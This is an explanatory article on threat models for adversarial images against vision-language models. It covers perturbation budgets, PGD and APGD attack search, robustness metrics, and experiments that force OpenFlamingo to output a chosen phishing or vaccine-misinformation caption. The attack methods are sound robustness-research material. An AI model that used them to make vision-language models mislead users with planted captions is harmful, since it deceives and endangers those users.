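# Threat models for adversarial images: attacker access and perturbation budgets of 1/255 and 4/255

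## What a threat model specifies

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misread it. The attacker computes the alteration, often using the model itself, and a person comparing the two pictures side by side may notice no difference. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces such attacks to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and dates their spread to deep image classifiers to 2013.

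The same thing happens to models that write about pictures. OpenFlamingo, an open-source model, captioned one photograph "A herd of horses grazing in a field." Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, then changed each of the photograph's colour values by at most 1/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the caption became "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket." Later models fail in similar ways. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, altered a picture of a flower within a limit of 0.003, and Google's Gemma 3 described it as "Green Slime/Fizz Pop Rocks".

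In both cases, the attackers had the model's weights and could edit the picture that the model described. An attacker who lacked the weights, or who controlled only a different picture in the prompt, might have failed. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and how the attacker may change the input.

### How a vision-language model reads images

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. The image goes to a vision encoder, often CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into vectors. A connecting module then makes these vectors usable by a language model. In LLaVA, a widely studied open model, a projection layer maps them into the space of the language model's word vectors, and they enter the prompt alongside the words. OpenFlamingo instead adds attention layers inside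 the language model that bring information from the image vectors into its processing of the text.

From there the language model works as usual. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole caption y for an image x is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

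Anyone who has the model's weights can run its calculation backwards to find how a tiny increase in each colour value of the image would change the likelihood of a given caption. These slopes make up the gradient, which most attacks in this field depend on.

Some models accept several images in one prompt. In few-shot prompting, the user or the application places a few example images, called context images, before the query image. Each context image has its caption or answer, so that the model picks up the task and the format. The query image is followed only by an opening such as "Output:", which the model completes. Four-shot prompting uses four context images, and zero-shot prompting uses none, although OpenFlamingo's zero-shot prompt still contains example captions without images.

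### The four parts

NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) classes adversarial images as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model but not the model itself. Attacks on the training data are called poisoning attacks. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) describes its threat model under the same three headings. For images, it helps to split capability into which inputs the attacker may alter and by how much, because a prompt can hold several images and the attacker may control only one.

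The attacker's goal is either untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack only has to make the output wrong, while a targeted attack has to produce an output the attacker chose, such as the caption "Please reset your password", which Schlarmann and Hein tried to force. For a classifier, any label except the right one is wrong. Captions and free-form answers have no such clear boundary between right and wrong, so researchers judge untargeted attacks on them in different ways. Schlarmann and Hein lower the probability of one human-written caption or answer and then score the resulting text. Fox and colleagues accept an answer if it matches any of the human answers, or if one string contains the other. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues measure how far the new description departs from the model's own description of the clean image, even if that description was inaccurate.

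As for knowledge, a white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. NIST's definition is broader and includes the training data, but access to the weights is what matters for computing an attack, and Schlarmann and Hein point out that everyone has this access to an open-source model. A gray-box attack uses the weights of one part of the model, usually the vision encoder. This is a realistic case, since developers often build on a public encoder: LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use a version of CLIP. (In NIST's usage the term covers any partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture without the weights.)

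Attackers without access to the model's weights have two main routes. The first is query access, which means they can submit inputs and observe the outputs. The term is unrelated to "query image". If the system returns confidence scores, attackers can use them to estimate the gradient; if it returns only a label, they can search along the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers. The second route is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the altered image on a different model and hopes that it also works on the target.

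A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. Vassilev and colleagues include such attacks in the white-box case, and they describe a history of defences that looked strong against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

A threat model also specifies which inputs the attacker may alter. Schlarmann and Hein set separate limits for the query image, ε_q, and the context images, ε_c. An attacker who controls only the query image has ε_c = 0, and the distinction disappears in zero-shot prompting, which has no context images. Most threat models of this kind also hold the text fixed. In the one used by Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, the prompt, the model's parameters and the inference procedure stay the same, and the attacker works on each image separately. A universal attack is harder because it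 has to find a single alteration that works on many inputs. Leaving the other inputs unaltered does not necessarily protect the model, since Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks on a single kind of input can compromise models that also receive clean information of another kind.

The last part is the size of the change. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the attacker may make to any single colour value. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

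|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i,

and x′ must remain a valid image, with all its values between 0 and 1. The set of images that satisfy the rule is the L-infinity ball around x. The name comes from the L-infinity norm, which measures a change by its largest single component. It puts no limit on how many values change, so the attacker may shift every one of them by the full ε at once. Other norms exist. The L2 norm, for example, limits the overall size of the change and lets a few values move a lot.

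### Robustness as a statement with conditions

With these parts in place, robustness has a precise meaning. Let f(x, p) be the text that the model f produces for image x and prompt p. The model is robust at x if

for every x′ in the L-infinity ball of radius ε around x, f(x′, p) is acceptable.

If the prompt contains several images, the statement has to hold for every permitted combination of changes, where ε_q limits changes to the query image and ε_c limits changes to the context images. "Acceptable" also needs a definition, since it may mean a correct answer or merely any output other than the attacker's chosen sentence.

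The claim "the model is robust" is incomplete without a value of ε, a list of the inputs under attack and a standard for the output, because a model can pass under one set of choices and fail under another. Some results still carry over between threat models. Robustness at 4/255 implies robustness at 1/255, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. At the same budget, robustness when the attacker may alter all images implies robustness when the attacker may alter only the query image. If the output is correct for every input in the ball, no attacker can force a particular false output. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, a model that never produces one particular target sentence may still produce many other wrong ones.

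The formula omits the attacker's knowledge because that knowledge does not change whether the ball contains a harmful image. It only affects how likely the attacker is to find one. One successful attack therefore disproves robustness at that image, but a failed attack does not prove it, since the attack may have missed a harmful image. So researchers test with white-box attacks even where real attackers would not have the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumptions very strong and justify them as a test against the worst case. They also complain that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because papers start from different assumptions and methods.

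A related approach is to look for the smallest change that makes the model fail, rather than fixing ε in advance. Fox and colleagues take this formulation from Carlini and colleagues, whose 2019 guidelines for testing defences they follow. In their experiments, however, Fox and colleagues use fixed budgets, as do Schlarmann and Hein.

### How PGD searches the ball

No one can check every image in the ball, so attackers search it. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does. For an untargeted attack, this can be the negative log-probability of the correct caption, and the attacker tries to raise it. For a targeted attack, the attacker takes the negative log-probability of the chosen sentence and tries to lower it. An untargeted search goes like this:

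1. Start from the original image, or from a random point close to it inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by a small fixed step α, up if the gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Project back: reset any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and clip everything to the range from 0 to 1.
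5. Repeat from the second step until the iterations run out.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and J for the loss:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇J(xᵗ)) )

Fox and colleagues used a budget of 2/255 and took five steps of about 0.00196, each a quarter of the budget. A colour value that starts at 0.5000 may end anywhere between 0.4922 and 0.5078. If its gradient stays positive, four steps take it to the upper edge, and the projection cancels the fifth. Other values will change direction on the way, as the gradient shifts with the rest of the image.

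An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step. PGD usually finds much stronger attacks because it recomputes the gradient at each step, but it can still end on an image that is far from the worst in the ball. APGD, the variant that Schlarmann and Hein use, adjusts the step size during the search, so the attacker only has to choose the number of iterations.

### How researchers score the result

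Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly under a stated attack and budget. On 500 questions about photographs, Fox and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-13B on clean images and 80.4% after the five-step attack at 2/255. The second figure is a robust accuracy, and it is an upper bound because a better search of the same ball could find more images that fool the model, while those already found would still count.

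Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves the stated goal. For targeted attacks, Schlarmann and Hein count a success only when the model's output contains the exact target caption. Attack success rate and robust accuracy need not add up to 100%. A targeted attack that garbles every caption but never produces the target caption has a success rate of zero, and the model's robust accuracy may also be zero.

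Captions are rarely just right or wrong, so captioning studies often report CIDEr, a score of how closely a caption matches human captions of the same image. It counts the runs of consecutive words they share and gives less weight to phrases that are common in the dataset. The lowest score is 0 and there is no fixed maximum. The best system that Schlarmann and Hein knew of in 2023 scored 155.1 on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. When they randomly shuffled 1,000 human captions 100 times, the average score was 3.01, so a model that scores around 3 does no better than randomly assigned captions.

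### The malicious user and the malicious third party

Who the attacker is affects every part of the threat model. A malicious user attacks the model directly, typically to get output that its developer tried to block, such as toxic text. NIST calls this a direct prompting attack, and a jailbreak is the best-known kind. Because this user uploads the image, it doesn't have to look normal to anyone else. Jailbreak studies have therefore allowed large changes. Schlarmann and Hein cite Qi and colleagues, who allowed changes of 16/255 and more in their search for a universal attack, and Carlini and colleagues, who set no limit.

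A malicious third party publishes an altered picture and waits for an honest user to give it to a model, rather than submitting it directly. NIST's nearest category is indirect prompt injection, where the attacker controls a web page or document that the model takes in, and the victim is often the user. Schlarmann and Hein consider captions that send users to a malicious website or give them false news. Users have good reason to believe such captions because the model is generally reliable on ordinary pictures. Visible tampering could spoil the deception, so Schlarmann and Hein deliberately used small budgets of 1/255 and 4/255. The third-party setting does not guarantee small changes, however. Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied it with no limit on the perturbation, and Schlarmann and Hein object that honest users would notice the result.

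The two attackers also control different inputs. A malicious user writes the text and can usually supply every image in the prompt. A third party who plants a picture online most plausibly controls only the query image, because the application's developer usually supplies the context images. If the application collects its examples from the web, the third party could tamper with those too. Resistance at 4/255 is relevant mainly to the third party. It is weak evidence of resistance to a malicious user, who can use a budget of 16/255 or paint over the picture.

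## What 1/255 and 4/255 mean, and where the numbers come from

Most image files store each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Software usually divides these values by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1 before passing the image to a model. A budget of 1/255 is therefore one step on the original scale, the smallest change an 8-bit file can store, and 4/255 is four steps.

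### What each budget allows

At 1/255, an attacker may leave a colour value of 120 unchanged or change it to 119 or 121. At 4/255, the attacker may choose any of the nine whole numbers from 116 to 124. Values near the ends of the scale have fewer options, since a value of 0 can only increase. The largest allowed change is 0.39% of the full range at 1/255 and 1.6% at 4/255.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. The attacker sets each one separately, so the choices multiply. If none of the values lies near an end of the scale, the ball at 1/255 contains 3 to the power of 150,528 different 8-bit images, a number with about 71,800 digits. The ball at 4/255 contains 9 to the same power, which is the square of that number.

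The overall size of a change depends on how many values move. The L2 norm measures it by squaring every change, adding the squares and taking the root. If a single value moves by 1/255, the L2 length is 0.0039. If all n values move by the full budget, it is

ε · √n,

which comes to 1.52 at 1/255 and 6.09 at 4/255 for the 224-by-224 image. The same L-infinity budget thus covers changes whose L2 lengths differ by a factor of 388.

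Engineers who work on image compression more often use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It compares the average squared change with the largest possible colour value, and a higher figure means a closer copy:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared change), in decibels (dB).

When every pixel value changes by ε, the mean squared change is ε², regardless of image size. The peak signal-to-noise ratio is then about 48 dB at 1/255 and 36 dB at 4/255. It falls by about 6 dB each time the budget doubles.

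| Budget | On the scale from 0 to 1 | Choices per value | Greatest L2 length (224 by 224) | Lowest PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.0039 | 3 | 1.52 | 48.1 dB |
| 2/255 | 0.0078 | 5 | 3.04 | 42.1 dB |
| 4/255 | 0.0157 | 9 | 6.09 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 0.0314 | 17 | 12.17 | 30.1 dB |
| 16/255 | 0.0627 | 33 | 24.34 | 24.0 dB |

The last two columns are limits, and real attacks often stay well within them. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, compared several attacks at 16/255, where the PSNR cannot fall below 24.0 dB. Three of them averaged between 28.5 and 29.7 dB. In the mildest of the three, the root-mean-square change was 0.033, about half of what the budget permits. The limit can also be used to check published figures. X-Transfer, another attack in the comparison, averaged 12.73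 dB, which is impossible if every image stays within 16/255, so at least some of its images must have exceeded that budget.

An L-infinity budget, as Kwak and colleagues describe it, limits each pixel separately, so leaving the sky untouched does not allow a larger change to a face. An L2 budget does allow that trade, which makes the two kinds of budget hard to compare. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), uses both, with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values. If all of them move by 8/255, the L2 length of the change is 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Yet the L2 budget lets a single value move by 0.5, or 127 levels, if nothing else changes. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, so a classifier can resist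 every change in one set and still fail on some in the other.

The total size of a perturbation also depends on image size. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lets each colour value change twice as much as 4/255 does on a 224-by-224 photograph, and the PSNR limit is lower, at 30 dB compared with 36 dB. But the greatest L2 length is 1.74 for the CIFAR-10 image and 6.09 for the larger photograph, because the photograph has 49 times as many values to change.

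### Why tiny changes add up

Changing one colour value by one level has almost no effect on a model's output, but 150,528 such changes can have a large effect if they all push the output in the same direction. In a linear model, this happens because the small effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its account of adversarial images on this argument.

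A linear model multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

If the attacker changes each value xᵢ by δᵢ, the score changes by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every term then contributes ε times the absolute size of its weight, and the total is

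ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average absolute weight. (Values already close to 0 or 1 may have less room to move, which lowers the total a little.) With an average weight of 0.01 and 150,528 values, the sum of the weights is 1,505. The score can move by 5.9 at 1/255 and by 23.6 at 4/255.

Suppose a logistic function turns the score into a probability. A score of −3 gives a probability of about 5%. Adding 5.9 raises the score to 2.9, which gives about 95%. Changing a single colour value with a weight of 0.01 by one level adds only about 0.00004 to the score.

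Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight has the size 0.01 and every value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.015. The attacker's shift is 388 times as large, again the square root of the number of values. This makes random noise a poor substitute for attacked images in training, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training on digits with random noise as large as the attack left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%.

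For a linear model, the calculation gives the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% without perturbation to 99% at a budget of 0.25.

Neural networks are not linear, and researchers have disagreed about how well the linear explanation applies to them. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the explanation as generally accepted but offered a different one. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) supported the linear explanation. It compared a network's real outputs on MNIST with a straight-line prediction and found excellent agreement at small budgets. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) used a different measurement and concluded the opposite. Many networks are made of pieces within which the output is exactly linear, and the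 slope changes from one piece to the next. If the linear explanation were literally true, the original image and the attacked one should lie on the same piece, but the path between them crossed many pieces, and more than a path in a random direction did.

The findings are compatible because a path can cross many borders and still run close to a straight line if the slope changes little at each one. A linear estimate can therefore be good over short distances, even though strict linearity fails. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment consistent with this. At small budgets, the one-step attack often found images close to those from PGD. As the budget grew, the successful changes became less related to the gradient at the original image. The linear estimate should therefore be better at 1/255 than at 4/255,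 although we can't infer from this how good it is for any particular vision-language model.

An image twice as wide and twice as high has four times as many values (n in the formula), so the same ε moves a linear score four times as far if the average weight stays the same. But a model trained on larger images may well have smaller weights. More values also do not always help the attacker in practice. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, altered short videos at 2/255 so that the open model Qwen3-VL would report the content of a different video. The attack met its strict success criterion on 57.8% of the videos when the model read 4 frames, and on 60.9% when it read 20 frames, which gave the attacker five times as many values to change. The extra frames also contain more of the original scene, which the attacker has to overwrite.

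The same arithmetic applies to prompts with several images. Four context images and a query image, each 224 by 224, have 752,640 colour values in total. In a linear model with an average weight of 0.01 for each image, altering all five images at 1/255 could move the score by 29.5, compared with 23.6 for altering only the query image at 4/255. A real vision-language model may give the context images less weight than the query image, so this example shows only that the number of images attacked can matter as much as the budget.

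### What carries over from one budget to another

Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so an attack that succeeds at the smaller budget also succeeds at the larger one, and a model that is robust at 4/255 is also robust at 1/255.

Neither inference works in reverse, because a model can withstand every attack on an image at 1/255 and still fail at 4/255. Suppose that the linear model above gives an image a score of 10 and that its answer becomes wrong if the score falls below 0. At 1/255, the attacker can lower the score by at most 5.9, to 4.1, so the answer stays correct. At 4/255, the attacker can lower it by up to 23.6, which is enough to make the answer wrong. The smallest budget that brings the score to zero is 10 ÷ 1,505, or 0.0066, about 1.7 levels.

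When a prompt contains several images, some threat models cannot be ranked by strength. One threat model contains another only if its budget is at least as large for every image. An attacker who can change the query image by up to 4/255 but cannot change the context images can make changes that an attacker limited to 1/255 on every image cannot, and vice versa. A model can therefore withstand either attacker and still fail against the other.

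These inferences concern true robustness, which researchers rarely know. Croce and colleagues explain that calculating it exactly is generally infeasible, and is NP-hard (in practice, impossible at scale) even for some networks with a single layer. Researchers can instead use an attack to get an upper bound on robust accuracy and a certificate to get a lower one. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a given image alters the answer, like the calculation that the score of 10 cannot fall below 4.1. For deep networks, these proofs have to rely on cautious estimates of how far the output can move, so they miss many images that are robust.

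Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly. If an attack at 4/255 succeeds on 300 of them and a certificate covers 450 others, the true robust accuracy on these images is between 45% and 70%. The other 250 images may or may not be robust. Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds on RobustBench because these are usually much closer to the true value than lower bounds are.

How close a measured robust accuracy is to the true value depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with attacks of increasing strength. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. To make such figures comparable, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Adding one more attack to the evaluation of the top CIFAR-10 model in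 2021 lowered its robust accuracy only from 66.58% to 66.56%. That small drop is reassuring, but 66.56% is still an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

If an attack at 1/255 leaves a model with 20% accuracy, its true robust accuracy is at most 20% at both 1/255 and 4/255. If a certificate covers 40% of the images at 4/255, it also covers them at 1/255. But if an attack at 4/255 leaves 60% accuracy, that result doesn't bound robust accuracy at 1/255. The true figure at 4/255 may be far below 60%, and the true figure at 1/255 may be equal to that unknown value or anywhere above it.

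Because the searches are imperfect, a larger budget can produce a lower success rate. Zhang and colleagues also tested a modified version of another attack, PA-Attack, on 128 videos. The model confirmed seeing the attacker's chosen content in 20.3% of them at 8/255, but in only 15.6% at 16/255. A perfect attacker would never do worse with a larger budget, so the drop reflects the imperfect search rather than greater robustness at 16/255.

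### When equal budgets are not comparable

Two papers can both use ε = 4/255 but allow different changes, most simply because their colour values are on different scales. Some software stores colour values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so one level there is 2/255. On that scale, a budget of 4/255 allows a change of only two levels, and a budget of 1/255 allows half a level. Other papers leave the values on the scale from 0 to 255, so when Mądry and colleagues write ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, they mean 8/255 in the notation used here.

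Normalisation causes a larger discrepancy. Before an image enters a network, software often subtracts the training data's mean colour value and divides by the standard deviation, σ. A change of ε in the original value then becomes ε/σ. If σ is 0.25, a change of one level (1/255) becomes 4/255, so a budget of 4/255 on normalised values allows a change of only one level in the original image.

The best-known small budget is easy to misread for this reason. Goodfellow and colleagues made the image classifier GoogLeNet misclassify a photograph using a perturbation of ε = 0.007. They explain that this is the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers, so it stands for one level, or 1/255 in current notation. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be 1.8 levels. Their budget of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 is even harder to translate, because they applied it to heavily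 preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

Rounding adds a problem that is worst at the smallest budgets. Attackers need gradients to search for a perturbation, so they use fractional colour values. If values were rounded to whole levels during the search, a tiny increase from 120.2 would still give 120, and the unchanged output would hide the gradient. Croce and colleagues keep classifiers that round their inputs out of RobustBench, partly because gradient attacks fail on them whether or not they are robust. Because the search uses fractional values, it ends on an image that an 8-bit file cannot store exactly. Saving the image rounds 120.4 back to 120 and 120.6 up to 121.

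If the original is an 8-bit image and the budget is a whole number of levels, rounding the adversarial image to the nearest level never takes it out of the ball. But the rounded image differs from the one that worked during the search. Rounding can change each value by up to half a level, which is half of the budget at 1/255 and an eighth of it at 4/255.

Step sizes show how much of a search takes place between the levels. At 2/255, Fox and colleagues used steps of half a level. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) moved each value by a quarter of the budget per step and kept the first image with the desired effect on the model's internal activations. At 1/255, an image found after one such step would differ from the original by at most a quarter of a level, and rounding would undo the whole attack. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this by rounding every attacked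 image to 8 bits, saving it losslessly and scoring only the saved version. They warn against counting an attack as successful because it works in floating point during the search.

The Gemma 3 example of Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues has a limit of 0.003, which would be about three-quarters of a level if it applies to values between 0 and 1. Changing any pixel value in an 8-bit image would then exceed the limit, because the smallest possible change is one level. An attacker who has to deliver an ordinary image file could not use that budget, but one who can feed numbers directly into the model could.

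The last difference is whether the attacker alters the image before or after the software resizes it. Suppose the software shrinks a 448 by 448 pixel image to 224 by 224 by averaging blocks of four pixels. If none of the four values changes by more than ε, neither does their average, so the resized image stays within the budget. Bicubic interpolation, another common method, gives some neighbouring pixels a negative weight. An attacker can change those pixels in the opposite direction to the others, and the resized value can then change by slightly more than ε.

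If the software enlarges the picture instead, an attacker who edits the file controls fewer values than the model receives. Enlarging a 224-by-224 picture to 448 by 448 gives the model 602,112 colour values, but the file has only 150,528. An experiment that alters the enlarged picture therefore lets its attacker set four times as many values as someone editing the file could. Zhang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by resizing each picture before altering it, then saving it at dimensions that the model's software would not change. Their budgets therefore apply to a file that someone could submit, though at a size the attacker chose. They did not require the attack to survive later compression or rescaling.

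Resolution can also differ within a single comparison. The version of PA-Attack that Zhang and colleagues ran on photographs used larger images than their own method, which produced about 2.1 times as many input vectors for the language model. They point out that this favoured PA-Attack, because the same ε covered more pixels. RobustBench has the same issue on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because the classifiers it ranks use different image resolutions.

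### Where the standard budgets come from

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues justified very small budgets by how images are stored. An 8-bit file discards every difference smaller than one level, so they argued that a classifier should treat two inputs alike if they differ by less than that, whether or not people can see the difference. Their budget of one level for GoogLeNet came from this argument. For handwritten digits, they allowed a change of 0.25, or about 64 levels, for a different reason. Each pixel in those images is essentially either ink or no ink, so its value can change a lot before its meaning does, and people could still read the altered digits.

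In 2017, Mądry and colleagues based the argument on perception instead. They wrote that the permitted changes should capture which images look alike, and they took the L-infinity ball as a natural way to do this that others had recently studied. They used budgets of 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Their argument supports using a ball but gives no reason to choose 8 levels over 6 or 10. They also noted that a budget above 0.5 makes no sense, because an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell the results apart. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which they took as a sign that its attack was too weak.

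In 2020, RobustBench set fixed budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these values from the existing literature and justified them by requiring that an image's true label stay the same under any perturbation within the budget. This condition is weaker than invisibility, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog even if a faint pattern is visible across it. Croce and colleagues also call resistance to such small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark in the field.

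Larger budgets are common for attackers who lack the target model's weights, even on photographs of the same kind. Kwak and colleagues allowed 16/255 on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition in adversarial attacks and defences. They justify using an L-infinity limit, which makes visible traces less likely, but do not explain why they set it at 16/255. According to Zhang and colleagues, most attacks that rely on transfer between vision-language models use between 8/255 and 16/255. So 4/255 and 16/255 are both ordinary choices for photographs of this size, and the choice depends largely on what the attacker knows.

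Research on CLIP developed a smaller scale of budgets. TeCoA, a 2022 method by Mao and colleagues, makes CLIP's vision encoder more robust by training it further on attacked images. Its budget of 1/255 became a reference point for later defences. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) ran AutoAttack at 1/255. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) adopted 1/255 from TeCoA as a "light setting" and added 2/255 as a stronger one. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) put its tests at 4/255 in an appendix on adapting to a "larger perturbation budget", although 4/255 is the standard test for the classifiers on RobustBench. The values in these papers come mainly from earlier work, which keeps results comparable but does not connect the values to any particular attacker.

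Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, gave a more practical reason for going below the ImageNet standard. They trained one CLIP encoder at 4/255, because that was standard, and another at 2/255, because training at a larger budget harms performance on clean images more. The encoder trained at 2/255 stayed close to the original CLIP on clean images and still showed some resistance when they attacked it at 4/255. The choice of 2/255 reflects how much clean performance the defender is willing to lose, whereas Schlarmann and Hein had chosen 1/255 and 4/255 a year earlier with the attacker's need for stealth in mind.

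Papers from 2026 use budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked vision-language models at 1/255, which they describe as one 8-bit level per colour value, and raised the budget to 4/255 and 8/255 for a model that was harder to manipulate. Zhang and colleagues tested 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels because they suspected that small budgets seemed safe only because the attacks were weak. Earlier attempts to make a model see a different picture had seldom gone below 4/255 and had limited success at or below it. In their view, part of the larger budgets in other papers goes to replacing the picture's content, and the rest helps the attack work on an unfamiliar model or survive compression. They gave their attacker the model's weights and a file that reached the model unaltered, so that the budget would measure only the change needed to replace the content. A success at 16/255 against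 a closed commercial model and a failure at 4/255 with full access to the weights therefore do not show that a single threshold lies between the two budgets.

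## Experiments that alter the query image or every image

In an early experiment in 2023, Schlarmann and Hein measured how much an attacker gains from being able to change the context images as well as the query image. They attacked a version of OpenFlamingo 9B built on the language model MPT-7B, and prompted it with either no context images or four. With four, they compared an attacker who alters only the query image with one who alters all five images. They ran every attack at budgets of both 1/255 and 4/255.

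Both attackers work on the same objective. Let q be the query image, c the context images and z the text that goes with them, and let y be a correct caption of m tokens. An untargeted attacker looks for the changes δ_q and δ_c that make the caption least likely:

maximise −[ log p(y₁ | z, q + δ_q, c + δ_c) + … + log p(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, z, q + δ_q, c + δ_c) ],

with δ_q limited by ε_q and δ_c by ε_c.

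When ε_c = 0, the attacker searches only over δ_q. An attacker who controls every image has ε_c = ε_q. The formula always includes the context images and their text, so even an attacker who cannot change them knows exactly what they are.

Each search ran for 500 iterations of APGD, the most that Schlarmann and Hein could run. They also halved APGD's usual initial step size, from 2ε to ε, because this made the attack stronger.

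### Forcing a chosen sentence

For the targeted attacks on COCO photographs, Schlarmann and Hein chose a four-word sentence and an eight-word sentence. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the model's output contained the whole sentence.

| Target sentence | Budget | No context images | Four context images, attacker alters only the query | Four context images, attacker alters all five |
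|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 1/255 | 51.66 | 53.20 | 86.00 |
| "Please reset your password" | 4/255 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 1/255 | 4.00 | 4.3 | 23.20 |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4/255 | 83.80 | 89.3 | 100 |

Four clean context images did not protect the model. Wherever there was room for a difference, the attack on the query image succeeded slightly more often with them than without. Two of the differences are too small to mean much, since rates near 50% measured on about 1,000 photographs can easily differ by 1.5 points by chance. The rise from 83.80% to 89.3% is harder to attribute to chance, but its cause is not clear from the experiment.

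Control of the context images, by contrast, helped the attacker a great deal at 1/255. It raised the success rate for the password sentence from 53.20% to 86.00%, so the wider attack succeeded on about 70% of the photographs where the narrower one had failed. For the vaccination sentence, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.20%. The password sentence gained more percentage points (32.8 against 18.9), but the rate for the vaccination sentence grew by a much larger factor (5.4 against 1.6). At 4/255, the wider access multiplied the success rate for the vaccination sentence by only 1.1. In relative terms, control of the context images helped the attacker most when the budget was small and the target difficult.

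At 4/255, every attacker succeeded every time with the password sentence, so the results show no difference between them. Someone who ran only that test might conclude that control of the context images does not matter. Another experiment by Schlarmann and Hein suggests that the attacker did not need the full budget there. They took the finished zero-shot attacks for the password sentence and kept only the largest 60% of the pixel changes. The attack at 4/255 remained strong, while the attack at 1/255 needed more of its changes to work.

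The gap between the attackers also appears when partial matches count. Schlarmann and Hein measured BLEU-4, which scores the overlap between the output and the target sentence from 0 to 100. For the vaccination sentence at 1/255, the score was 11.33 when they altered only the query image and 37.50 when they altered all five images. Both scores are higher than the corresponding exact-match success rates, which suggests that some failed attacks still produced part of the sentence.

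In the table, an attacker who could change only the query image, by up to 4/255, succeeded more often against OpenFlamingo than one who could change all five images by up to 1/255. The success rates were 100% and 86.00% for one sentence, and 89.3% and 23.20% for the other. In the earlier linear example, the attacker with five images could move the score further. The results probably differ because OpenFlamingo's output depends more on the query image than on any of the context images. Both attackers also had 500 steps, which may have held back the one with five images, who had five times as many colour values to set.

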